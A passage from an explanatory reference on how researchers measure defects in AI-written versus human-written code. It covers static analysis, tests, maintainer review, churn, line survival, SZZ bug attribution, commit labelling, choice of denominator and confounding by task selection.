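The larger difficulty is that prompted snippets differ from shipped software. The human functions came from popular projects, where other people had usually had a chance to review, test and repair them before anyone collected them. The AI functions were first drafts, written by models that could not see the rest of the project, run the code or ask what the description meant. For example, a model asked to write "connect to the bookings database" without knowing where the site keeps its password may put an invented one in the code, and the scanner will flag it. A developer or agent working inside the project would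 more likely use the existing connection. The most common warning in the models' Python code was for inputs that a function accepts but never uses, as one would also expect if a model cannot see what the surrounding program needs them for.

Reviewers and scanners remove some weaknesses before code ships. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* reports 1.14 times as many security findings per line in AI code as in human code, but it examined code that projects had already accepted. Among Cotroneo's Java snippets, ChatGPT wrote 2.7 times as many flagged functions as humans did. The models, languages and units differ, so the gap between these ratios cannot be attributed entirely to later checks. The models are also old, with the ChatGPT answers dating from April 2023. All three models wrote single functions from single prompts, whereas a coding agent can read the project and revise its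 work.

Static analysis can also make AI code look better than it is. A scanner detects only patterns that somebody has written a rule for, so tidy code based on a misunderstanding of the request will pass. For example, no rule covers a refund policy that ignores time zones.

### Tests

Tests run the code, so they come closer to measuring correctness than a scanner does, but a solution can pass every test and still be unfit to merge.

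For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the developers' tests, all needed more tests of their own, three had gaps in their documentation and three had formatting or similar problems, but only one got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one.

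This was a small pilot. If half of all passing solutions were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. METR's own staff judged the solutions and did not judge any human-written ones for comparison.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a stronger test. Four maintainers (the developers who decide what a project accepts) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which solutions were human-written.

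The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. Without this baseline, a reader would blame AI for rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewers. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores from the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the reviewers' strictness.

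The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 solutions. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% acceptance could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR also found that test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but considers this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

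A rejected solution does not necessarily contain a bug. Some failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, but others were only wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR also gave the agents only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The results show that test pass rates overstate how much AI work is ready to use, but not that AI agents are worse than human developers under equal conditions.

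Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. For example, a test might require an error message whose wording the task never specified. This puts AI at a disadvantage against the original human solution, which passes because its author wrote the tests to fit it. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 tasks it checked from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for such tests. The problem may be more common in less carefully screened benchmarks.

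Newer benchmarks are designed to measure directly whether code is ready to merge. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes one from Cognition, the company behind Devin. In June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest tasks. That score cannot give a failure rate for ordinary work, though Hyrax's headline presents it as an 86.6% failure rate for AI pull requests.

### Rewriting soon after the commit

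Code that developers rewrite within days may have had something wrong with it. Harding (2024), who heads GitClear, a company that analyses developers' work, measured such rewriting as "churn", the percentage of lines reverted or updated less than two weeks after they were written. From 153 million changed lines dated 2020 to 2023, he projected that churn in 2024 would be double its level in 2021, before AI assistants became common.

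GitClear has repeated the analysis on larger datasets. Its latest analysis covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026, about a quarter of them in AI-assisted commits. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplicated code rose by 81%, and moving existing code to new places, a sign of reuse, fell by 70%. Harding said that churn, the measure that first drew attention, had increased "only somewhat".

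AI was not the only thing that changed between the years these series compare. On Kodus's platform, the median pull request grew from 73 to 157 lines between January 2025 and May 2026, mostly because the platform gained customers who already wrote longer pull requests. Among 24 teams that Kodus could follow from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the size rose by only 13%, with increases in 13 teams and decreases in 11. A similar change in GitClear's customers could raise or lower churn without any team changing its habits.

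GitClear later obtained usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which allowed it to compare developers directly. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore between 0.9 and 2.3 times that of non-users, so most of the ninefold difference reflects how much more code they wrote. GitClear also tried to work out how much of the productivity gap exists because better developers choose to use more AI.

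Churn can also rise without any increase in faults. A developer who commits a rough draft on Monday and improves it on Thursday adds to churn, while one who keeps the draft private until Thursday does not. Second drafts take little effort with agents, so their users may rewrite more code that was already good enough.

### Survival over months

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) followed individual lines for longer to test the belief that AI code is disposable. They used 210,184 lines from 201 open-source projects. By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted 53.9% of the lines written by AI agents and 69.3% of those written by humans, a relative difference of 22%. The hazard ratio was 0.84, meaning that at any given moment an agent's line was 16% less likely to be modified than a human's.

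The 95% interval around that ratio was narrow, from 0.833 to 0.852, because the analysis treated every line as separate evidence. In a revised analysis of 648,959 lines from 215 projects, Rahman and Shihab compared code only within the same project, weighted each pull request equally and allowed for the tendency of lines in one pull request to change together. The estimate barely changed, at 0.83, but its interval became about ten times as wide, from 0.75 to 0.93. When they weighted every line equally, so that a few enormous pull requests dominated the result, the ratio was 0.91 and the interval included 1.

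Copied code had an even larger effect on the raw percentages. About a third of the human lines, but under 4% of the agents' lines, were in folders for third-party or machine-generated code. When a project updates a copied library, it may replace every line at once, even if nobody has found a defect in any of them. When every line counted equally, developers had modified 50.3% of human lines with those folders included and 30.1% without them. The agents' figure was about 23% either way. Rahman and colleagues later re-ran the designs of five published studies on a single dataset and found that one measurement choice was enough to change the result of each.

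The revised study also shows how GitClear's two-week window can affect a comparison of agent and human code. Within 14 days, developers had modified 9.6% of human lines, 8.3% of lines from agents that people supervise closely and 12.0% of lines from Devin. Over that period, the hazard ratio for all agents together relative to human code was 1.01, or practically no difference. It fell to 0.85 between two weeks and three months, and to 0.65 after that. A two-week measure of churn would therefore have shown agent and human code doing equally well, even though agent code survived better in the long term.

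The agents' code lasted longer, but this may not be because it was better. Developers might leave a hotel site's refund rule unchanged for a year because it works. They might also leave a year-end export unchanged because only one accountant uses it, or avoid complicated date calculations because the person who prompted the agent never understood them and nobody wants to break them.

There is some evidence that it matters which files the code is in. When Rahman and Shihab adjusted for each file's history, including how often developers had recently changed it, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.88. Agents' lines thus tended to be in less frequently changed files, which explains about a quarter of their advantage. Rahman and Shihab also found that bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, too small a difference to suggest that agent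 code had many more hidden faults. But the comparison covers only code that developers changed, so it cannot detect faults in code they avoid touching.

GitClear's data make that last possibility more plausible. Changes to code that nobody had touched for more than a year fell by 74% between 2023 and 2026, and Harding regards this decline as neglect. In a survival study, the same trend would count in the code's favour. GitClear also found 47% more code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause. If the refund program silently returns zero for an unexpected date instead of crashing, developers may leave it alone for longer than code that fails visibly.

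The table lists the main ways in which each proxy can mislead, and a check that would reveal the problem.

| Proxy | When it penalises AI code | When it favours AI code | Check that would expose the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review comments | AI pull requests are longer, or the reviewer flags matters of house style | An AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI writer | Compare pull requests of similar length, and have people who don't know the author judge a random sample of comments and look for missed faults |
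| Static analysis | The AI wrote snippets without seeing the project | The code is empty, or its faults match no known pattern | Scan merged code as well as snippets, leave out each common rule in turn, and run independent tests |
| Tests | The tests demand details that the task never mentioned | The tests miss side effects and poor maintainability | Have maintainers review passing and failing solutions, mixed with human ones, without knowing who wrote them |
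| Rewriting within two weeks | AI users commit more early drafts, or the mix of teams changes | Faults take longer than two weeks to surface | Follow the same teams, extend the window, and count only rewrites that repair a fault |
| Survival over months | Developers build on AI code more often, so they change it for reasons other than faults | People rarely use the code, or avoid it because they don't understand it | Compare lines in equally busy files, and test or inspect a random sample of untouched lines |

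## Who wrote the code, and defects per what

To tell whether AI makes code better or worse, researchers need more than a perfect list of defects. They also have to find the commit that caused each defect, decide whether AI wrote that commit, and divide the number of defects by some amount of code or work.

### How researchers identify AI code

Git does not record whether a person or a program wrote a line, but many coding agents leave a marker. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, normally ends its commit messages with a line naming Claude as co-author. Copilot's agent commits under its own account. Codex doesn't sign its commits, but the names of its branches (separate lines of work in Git) usually start with a standard prefix. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues compiled nearly 200 such markers for 63 agents. When they checked about 400 flagged commits by hand, only 2%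 were clear mistakes and another 5% were borderline.

A marker is therefore good evidence that AI took part, but its absence only weakly suggests that AI wasn't involved. Developers can turn off Claude Code's trailer, and some check an agent's work and then commit it themselves. Robbes and colleagues count all such commits as human. Markers also don't show how much of a commit AI wrote. Some projects squash each pull request into a single commit, which counts as AI-assisted even if an agent wrote only part of it.

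Logs from AI tools can reveal unmarked use. GitKraken's *AI-Assisted Percentage* counts a change as AI-assisted if it has a co-author trailer, or if the developer used Claude Code, Codex or Cursor within 60 minutes of it. GitKraken acknowledges that this wrongly counts changes by people who leave Claude running while they write code unaided, and misses changes by people who used AI two hours before committing. For a pull request, the period runs from the first commit to the merge, plus the hour's margin. A pull request that stays open for a week therefore counts as AI-assisted if its author uses AI for anything that week. If difficult changes stay open longer, this rule puts more of them in the AI group.

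Researchers can also use logs to classify developers instead of changes, as GitClear did when it compared heavy AI users with non-users. Code that a heavy user writes by hand then counts towards the AI group.

Stylistic classifiers use patterns in naming, comments and layout, so they work on code with no marker or log. Even a fairly accurate one can put a lot of human code in the AI group. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of AI code and 10% of human code. If AI wrote 20% of all the code, the flagged code consists of AI code amounting to 18% of the total and human code amounting to 8%, so people wrote nearly a third of it. Style may also correlate with quality. A classifier that treats thorough comments as a sign of AI will put the best-documented human code in the AI group.

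The remaining method relies on what developers say. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for code comments that credited an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". They found 19,816 files that contained some AI code. When they checked their filtering rules by hand, they found AI code in 88 of 100 accepted files and 5 of 100 rejected ones. Because a file often contains both human and AI code, they then identified the function or file that each comment described.

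Mao and colleagues took their human code from before each project's first known AI commit, so it is less likely to include unlabelled AI code. A defect study that copied this design would have to allow for the human code being older.

### What share of code AI writes

One often-quoted estimate puts AI's share of code at 51.9%, and another puts it at about a quarter. In *AI-Assisted Coding*, flamehaven (2026) traced the first, which Veracode had cited, to the developer-research company DX, and the second to GitClear.

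DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) averages developers' own estimates of their share of AI-written code at more than 400 companies between April and June 2026. According to DX's *AI generated merged code holds steady at 30* (2026), the survey asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. DX interprets the answers as the share of coding work that developers delegate to AI, not as a count of lines. The estimates could be too low because developers may overlook code from autonomous agents, or too high because they may exaggerate their AI use to look good at work. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because DX has published two figures for January to March 2026. It first reported 27.4%, but DX's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives 34%. The share nearly doubled in three months if the first figure is right, or rose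 by about half if the second is.

GitClear's figure comes from repositories and is a share of commits, so both figures could be true of the same code. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. If these were means and a quarter of commits were AI-assisted, those commits would contain 48% of added lines. Medians can differ from means, so this only illustrates how much the AI-assisted share depends on whether it is measured in commits or lines.

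Counts of explicit markers in open-source projects are far lower. RedMonk, an analyst firm, could attribute to AI less than 1% of about 24,000 commits made to 15 infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, found markers on 4.13% of commits over the same six months in a much larger set of projects behind widely used software packages. Using a different set of projects raised the share by three percentage points, and looking for more kinds of marker raised it by about half a point. A single company can also dominate the share. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, it was 6.84% over a full year but fell to 0.88% when Nesbitt left out repositories under Microsoft-related accounts.

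A change in a tool's settings can look like a change in how much people use it. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* reports that Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month through the spring. Samples of marked code also come mostly from a few tools. Amplifying (2026) attributes 83% of visible agent output to Claude Code, so a study of marked commits may reveal little about other agents.

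At the other extreme, Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* attributes at least 82.6% of the software company's new code to AI by June 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Where and when | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | Lines of new code attributed to AI | One company, June 2026 | At least 82.6% |
| DX | Developers' estimates of their merged code | Over 400 companies, April–June 2026 | 51.9% |
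| GitClear, as reported by LeadDev | AI-assisted commits | 623 million code changes, 2023–2026 | About 25% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of a coding agent | 128,018 GitHub projects, to February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Nesbitt | Commits with an explicit marker | 5,682 repositories, July 2026 | 5.3% |
| RedMonk | Commits with an agent as author or co-author | 15 projects, January–June 2026 | Under 1% |

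### How wrong labels distort the comparison

The gap between what developers report and what markers reveal suggests that many "human" samples contain AI code. If AI code has r times as many defects as human code, and a share m of the human group is really unlabelled AI code, then:

measured ratio = r / (1 + m(r − 1))

If AI code truly has twice the defect rate of human code, and 30% of the human group is unlabelled AI code, the measured ratio is 2/1.3 = 1.54. If AI code has half the defect rate, the measured ratio is 0.5/0.85 = 0.59. In both cases the measured difference is smaller than the true one. Human code in the AI group shrinks it further. If people wrote 10% of that group, the measured ratio in the first case falls from 1.54 to 1.9/1.3 = 1.46.

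Counting unmarked AI code as human can make AI code look better than it is. For example, if 30% of CodeRabbit's human group was unmarked AI work of the same quality as the marked AI work, the true ratio of AI to human issues would be about 2.4, not 1.68.

The formula assumes that labelled AI code is as good as unlabelled AI code, which is false if only careful developers disclose their AI use. Suppose careful developers write 6 faults per 1,000 lines without AI and 9 with it, while careless developers write 12 and 18, so AI raises faults by half in both groups. Both groups write the same amount of code, half of it with AI. If only the careful developers disclose this, the AI group has 9 faults per 1,000 lines. The "human" group combines equal amounts of code with 6, 12 and 18 faults per 1,000 lines, which averages 12, so AI appears to cut faults by a quarter.

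The opposite may also happen. Robbes and colleagues suspect that a sizeable share of developers who want more oversight check the agent's work and commit it by hand, which leaves no trailer. If only careless developers leave markers, the code labelled AI has 18 faults per 1,000 lines and the code labelled human averages 9. AI then appears to double the fault rate, when it actually raises the rate by half.

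### Tracing a bug fix to its source

Labels are useful in a defect count only if researchers know which commit caused each bug. The usual method is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. The analysis of 112,000 commits posted by swatiahuja1 used it, for instance. SZZ works backwards from the repair:

1. Find a bug-fixing commit, usually by matching a bug number in its message to a report in the bug tracker.
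2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Use the version history to find the commit that last touched each of those lines before the fix. Git's "blame" command does this.
4. Discard any commit that came after the bug report, since it can't have caused the bug.
5. Blame the commits that remain.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Herbold and colleagues that half of the bug-fixing commits SZZ identifies in its first step are wrong because bug reports are mislabelled.

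Cosmetic changes cause errors in the third step. Suppose a developer writes the faulty refund rule in March, and an agent changes only its indentation in May. When someone repairs the rule in June, SZZ attributes the defect to the agent because the agent's commit was the last to touch the line. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) causes the same problem. If people use an agent mainly for tidying up, SZZ could attribute many old human mistakes to it.

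SZZ also misses many faults of omission. The June repair might only add a line that converts both times to the same time zone, which leaves no changed line to trace. In the Linux kernel, where developers had named the cause of each bug, Lyu and colleagues found that 17.47% of fixes were untraceable for this kind of reason. Other fixes change a different file from the one with the original mistake. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that line history cannot trace nearly a quarter of fixes in total. If agents' faults are more often omissions than people's are, SZZ will make agents look better by comparison.

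Researchers have developed many variants to correct these errors. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) tested several on 1,115 fixes from GitHub whose developers had named the commit responsible. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) ran a similar test on 200 Linux fixes. In the table, precision is the share of blamed commits that caused the bug, and recall is the share of the commits that caused bugs that the method found.

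| Method | What it changes | GitHub precision / recall | Linux precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | – | 0.39 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.60 |
| AG-SZZ | Ignores comments, blank lines and formatting | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.58 |
| MA-SZZ | Also ignores merges and changes to file properties | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.45 / 0.57 |
| RA-SZZ | Also ignores refactoring, in Java only | 0.35 / 0.45 (80 Java fixes) | 0.45 / 0.57 |
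| L-SZZ | Blames only the largest candidate commit | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| R-SZZ | Blames only the latest candidate commit | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.47 |
| LLM4SZZ | A language model judges the candidates | – | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| SZZ-Agent | An AI agent also searches the history of the repaired files | – | 0.78 / 0.76 |

On Linux, none of the older variants beat the original. The refactoring filter could not help because it works only on Java, and the kernel is mostly C. SZZ-Agent did at least as well on fixes published after its model's training data ended, so memorised answers don't explain its lead. But all these tests start from genuine fixes, so they leave out errors made in the first step, identifying which commits are fixes.

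When SZZ attributes bugs to the wrong commits, the measured difference between AI and human code can shrink or grow. Suppose AI commits caused 100 bugs and the same number of human commits caused 50. SZZ makes 150 attributions, of which half are correct, 50 to AI commits and 25 to human commits. If the 75 wrong attributions are split equally, the AI commits are assigned 87.5 bugs and the human commits 62.5, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2. If the AI commits are three times as long and receive three-quarters of the wrong attributions, the ratio becomes 2.4.

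### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a feature takes 100 lines and contains 1.0 defect on average when a person writes it alone. With AI, the same feature takes 180 lines and contains 1.4 defects. The AI-assisted version has 40% more defects, but its defect density is lower, at 7.8 per 1,000 lines compared with 10 for the human version. The density falls because the extra 80 lines add fewer defects per line than the original 100.

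The best evidence on how much more code developers write with AI comes from METR's early-2025 trial, which randomized whether they could use AI on each task. Kwa compared the code of the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI allowed. They added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls the central estimate sketchy. If AI had no effect on defects per task, the extra lines alone would make defects per line 18% to 61% lower. Some of those lines could be tests or additional functions rather than padding, and newer models may write more or less code than those of early 2025.

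AI-assisted changes are also longer in larger datasets, but the cause could be wordier code or the tasks developers use AI for. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit was nearly three times as long as the median for other commits. But 36% of a sample of Claude's commits added features, compared with 17% of human commits in an earlier study, and features tend to need more new lines. DX found that the median pull request at the same companies grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year, which it attributes to AI's verbosity. Developers may also have put more work into each pull request.

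Pull requests are no more stable as a unit, because a developer can submit one feature as a single pull request or split it into several. Suppose the hotel-booking company used to ship 10 features a month, each as one pull request. With AI it ships 20, each as two pull requests, and the time people spend using the site rises from 10,000 to 15,000 hours a month. With the defect rates above, and if users report every defect, the results are:

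| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 10 | 7.8 | How closely to inspect a given amount of code |
| Defects per pull request | 1.0 | 0.7 | How much checking each change needs before it merges |
| Defects per feature | 1.0 | 1.4 | Whether to use AI for the next feature |
| Defects per 1,000 user-hours | 1.0 | 1.9 | Whether the software is reliable enough for its users |
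| Total defects per month | 10 | 28 | How many people to assign to support and repairs |

For a company deciding whether to use AI, defects per feature is the most relevant of these measures because it holds the work constant. It is also harder to collect than defects per line or per commit. Git counts lines and commits automatically, but someone has to decide what counts as a feature and make sure the features built with AI are no easier than the others. A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty by randomly assigning whole tasks.

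Total defects can rise sharply while the defect rate per change stays steady. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the share of pull requests that developers reverted held steady while each reviewer's load roughly doubled. At Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion. Each change was about as safe as before, but engineers had about two and a half times as many incidents to respond to.

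## Differences in tasks, developers and projects

Even with complete defect records and correct labels, a comparison of AI and human code can be misleading because people choose when to use AI. They use it for some tasks and not others, some developers adopt it sooner, and some kinds of project use it more.

### Who uses AI, and for what

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* examined 489 Python projects and found that people used agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured work. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones and found that agents leaned towards documentation and test updates. These updates don't change how the software behaves, so they add to the number of AI changes without adding functional bugs, which makes AI look better. Robbes and colleagues found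 that new features were more common among Claude's commits than among human ones. This makes AI look worse, because new features leave more room for mistakes than small corrections do.

The choice of developers can also bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose experienced developers introduce a bug in 5% of their changes and beginners in 15%, with or without AI. If experienced developers write 70% of the AI-assisted changes and 40% of the others, the bug rates will be 8% with AI and 11% without. If beginners adopt AI more readily, so that experienced developers write 40% of the AI-assisted changes and 70% of the others, AI will appear to raise the rate from 8% to 11%. Comparing each developer's AI-assisted changes with the same person's unassisted ones removes this error. It doesn't remove the effect of task choice, because an experienced developer may give the agent routine work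 and keep harder tasks, such as time-zone calculations.

Projects that adopt AI early are often young and small. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The median project was about 17 months old and had three contributors. Small projects have few users to report bugs, which makes AI look better, but they may also have little testing or review, which makes AI look worse. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* found that the maintenance burden from agents' code was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review. If that relationship held over the whole range, the burden would be about 1.8 times as high in a project that reviewed nothing as in one that reviewed everything. But projects that skip review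 may differ from the others in many other ways.

Maintainers add another selection effect when they decide what to merge. In the 489 Python projects, they merged 90% of Codex's pull requests but only 38% of Devin's, and narrow, clearly defined tasks were generally the most likely to be merged. The study compared bugs only in merged work, 2,275 pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, and most of the differences it found were not statistically significant. This comparison helps a project judge how risky its accepted changes are. It is a weaker measure of how well the agents write code, because it excludes the work that maintainers rejected and the two samples may contain tasks of unequal difficulty.

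### How an average can reverse the result

Suppose we compare 1,000 changes made by people with 1,000 made by AI. People introduce a defect in 4% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones, and AI does so in 5% and 25%, so AI is worse at both. But 90% of the AI changes are easy, compared with 40% of the human ones.

| Task | Human changes | Defective | AI changes | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 16 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
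| Hard | 600 | 120 (20%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 136 (13.6%) | 1,000 | 70 (7.0%) |

Overall, AI appears to have about half as many defects as people do. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

Stratification corrects it by comparing easy tasks only with easy tasks and hard tasks only with hard ones. AI then has 25% more defects in each group. To get a single figure, a researcher can apply the human defect rates to the AI's mix of tasks. People would have introduced 36 defects in the 900 easy changes and 20 in the 100 hard ones, or 56 in total, compared with the AI's 70. In the notation from the first part of this reference, the raw difference of −6.6 percentage points splits into the effect of AI and the effect of its easier work:

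7.0 − 13.6 = (7.0 − 5.6) + (5.6 − 13.6) = 1.4 − 8.0

The size of AI's effect also depends on which tasks it does. If AI did the same mix of tasks as humans, its defect rate would be 17.0%, 3.4 points above the human rate. A company that saw only a small increase in defects while AI did easy work could see a larger increase than it expected when it gave AI the remaining tasks.

Stratification requires a record of each task's difficulty. Git doesn't keep one, so researchers usually rely on substitutes such as the number of lines changed. Suppose such a substitute correctly identifies 80% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. Among the changes it labels easy, 5.5% of the AI's and 8.4% of the humans' are defective. Among those it labels hard, the figures are 11.2% and 17.7%. AI still appears to be about a third better in both groups, because more of the human changes in each group are for tasks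 that are actually hard. Even if the substitute were 95% accurate, AI would look about as good as people, although its changes are 25% more likely to be defective on equally difficult tasks.

The timing of difficulty ratings also matters. A developer who has just spent two days on a bug will probably call the task hard, and one whose agent finished in five minutes may call it easy. A team can avoid this bias by recording an estimate of difficulty before anyone decides whether to use AI. If the team gives AI no hard tasks, stratification still can't show how AI would do on them.

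### The study of 112,000 commits

The analysis posted by swatiahuja1 reports one of the most favorable results for AI. It covers 112,382 commits in 28 public repositories from the first year in which agents were merging real pull requests. The team's detector used eight kinds of evidence to identify agents' commits. Six independent reviewers checked 124 commits without seeing the detector's output, and its precision was 96.2%.

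The team then separated three levels of AI involvement. Bot agents, such as Devin, work almost on their own. With human-driven agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, a developer steers and reviews the work. The third level contains commits with an AI co-author line and little other evidence.

The study used SZZ to find which commits had introduced bugs, and compared agent and human commits within the same repository so that a buggy project with many agents would not make agents look worse overall. The statistical model also adjusted for the number of lines added, lines deleted and files touched. Compared with human commits, those by human-driven agents had an odds ratio of 0.57 for introducing a bug, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.76. If a human commit of a given size had a 10% chance of introducing a bug, a human-driven agent's commit would have about a 6% chance. For bot agents the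 odds ratio was 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95), or about an 8% chance in the same example. The intervals overlap so much that the study provides little evidence of a difference between the two kinds of agent.

SZZ itself may bias the comparison, because the standard version does not count bug fixes as possible sources of new bugs, and agents do a disproportionate amount of the fixing. The team therefore required every result to be checked with a stricter version, B-SZZ, and would not accept any finding that appeared only under the standard one. For example, if fixes make up 15% of human commits and 30% of agent commits, and cause bugs as often as other commits do, agents will appear to have 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 times the human rate when there is no real difference. For this bias alone to produce a ratio of 0.57, about half of all agent commits would have to be fixes.

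The model also does not adjust for a commit's age, so agents will look better if their commits were newer on average. If bugs take an average of a year to be found, and agent commits have had four months of exposure while human commits have had six, the ratio would be 0.72. Combining this with the bias from fixes would give 0.82 × 0.72 = 0.59, very close to the reported result for human-driven agents. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that two moderate biases in the same direction can look like a large benefit.

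Task difficulty could have a similar effect, even among commits of the same size. If half of the human commits but only a fifth of the agent commits were hard, an AI with no effect on defects would have an odds ratio of 0.57, using the human defect rates from the worked example. If a third of the agent commits were hard, the ratio would be about 0.76, the upper end of the study's interval. Such an imbalance is plausible because people often use agents for routine work, though the adjustment for size will have removed some of it.

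The adjustments don't account for who the developer was, either. It would be useful to check the same developers' commits from before they used agents. If their odds of introducing a bug were already 0.7 times those of other developers, the remaining odds ratio for human-driven agents would be 0.57/0.7 = 0.81.

### When an adjustment for size hides an effect

The 112,000-commit study describes adjusting for commit size as essential, because size was the best predictor of whether a commit introduced a bug. If people gave agents smaller tasks, a comparison without the adjustment would make agents look too good. But AI also affects how many lines a task takes, so adjusting for size can remove part of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

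Suppose an agent writes 180 lines for a feature that a person would write in 100, and the chance of a bug rises from 10% to 18%. Adjusting for commit size means comparing the agent's commit with a 180-line human commit, which also has an 18% chance of a bug but probably adds nearly twice as much functionality. The comparison shows no difference, although the agent has raised the chance of a bug in this feature by 80%.

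Agents might write safer code per line without making the finished feature any safer. If Kwa's estimate of 1.83 times as many lines with AI applied here, and the odds of a bug rose in proportion to length, the headline odds ratio of 0.57 would become 1.04 (0.57 × 1.83) for the same task. Across the interval around Kwa's estimate alone, the ratio would range from 0.70 to 1.46.

Matching code by length leads to the same problem. Mao and colleagues paired each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code from the same repository, in the same language and, where possible, a nearby folder. They aimed to match length to within 20%. After matching, they found only small differences on more than 50 measures, much smaller than in laboratory studies. This is good evidence that projects and file types explain some of the differences people attribute to AI. But if AI takes 60 lines to do what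 a person does in 40, human code of similar length will usually do more.

Leaving size out of the analysis can bias the comparison, because people may give agents larger or smaller tasks than the ones they do themselves. Researchers need a measure of the task that does not depend on the code, such as an estimate of its size made before work starts.

### Projects before and after Cursor

He and colleagues took a different approach and followed whole projects over time, with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the hotel-booking company adopts Cursor and the number of scanner warnings in its codebase rises from 100 to 150. A similar company that doesn't adopt Cursor goes from 100 to 130 in the same months. The method subtracts the second company's change from the first's:

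(150 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 20

Suppose warnings rise by 50 at a company that adopts Cursor and from 100 to 130 at one that doesn't. A difference-in-differences analysis would attribute 20 of the 50 extra warnings to Cursor and the other 30 to changes that affected both companies. Differences that stay constant, such as the programming language, cancel out. The companies can start at different levels, but the choice of scale matters if they do. If the other company had gone from 200 to 260, it would also have grown by 30%, but subtracting the raw counts would suggest that Cursor had prevented 10 warnings. He and colleagues therefore used logarithms to compare percentage changes.

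The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Cursor, the adopters' outcomes would have changed in the same way as those of the other projects. If a company installs Cursor in the week it starts rebuilding its booking system, this assumption fails and Cursor looks worse than it is, because the rebuild would have added warnings anyway. The bias runs the other way if a company adopts Cursor as part of a drive to clean up its code. If the comparison projects use other AI tools, the estimate measures Cursor's effect relative to those tools, not relative to working without AI.

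The study dated adoption from the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file, usually between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared the adopters with 1,380 projects that had no such file but had the same main language and similar recent activity. In the months after adoption, the adopters' scanner warnings rose by 30% relative to the comparison projects (95% interval about 18% to 44%). Their code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42% (about 27% to 57%). Development speed, measured by commits, was up 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

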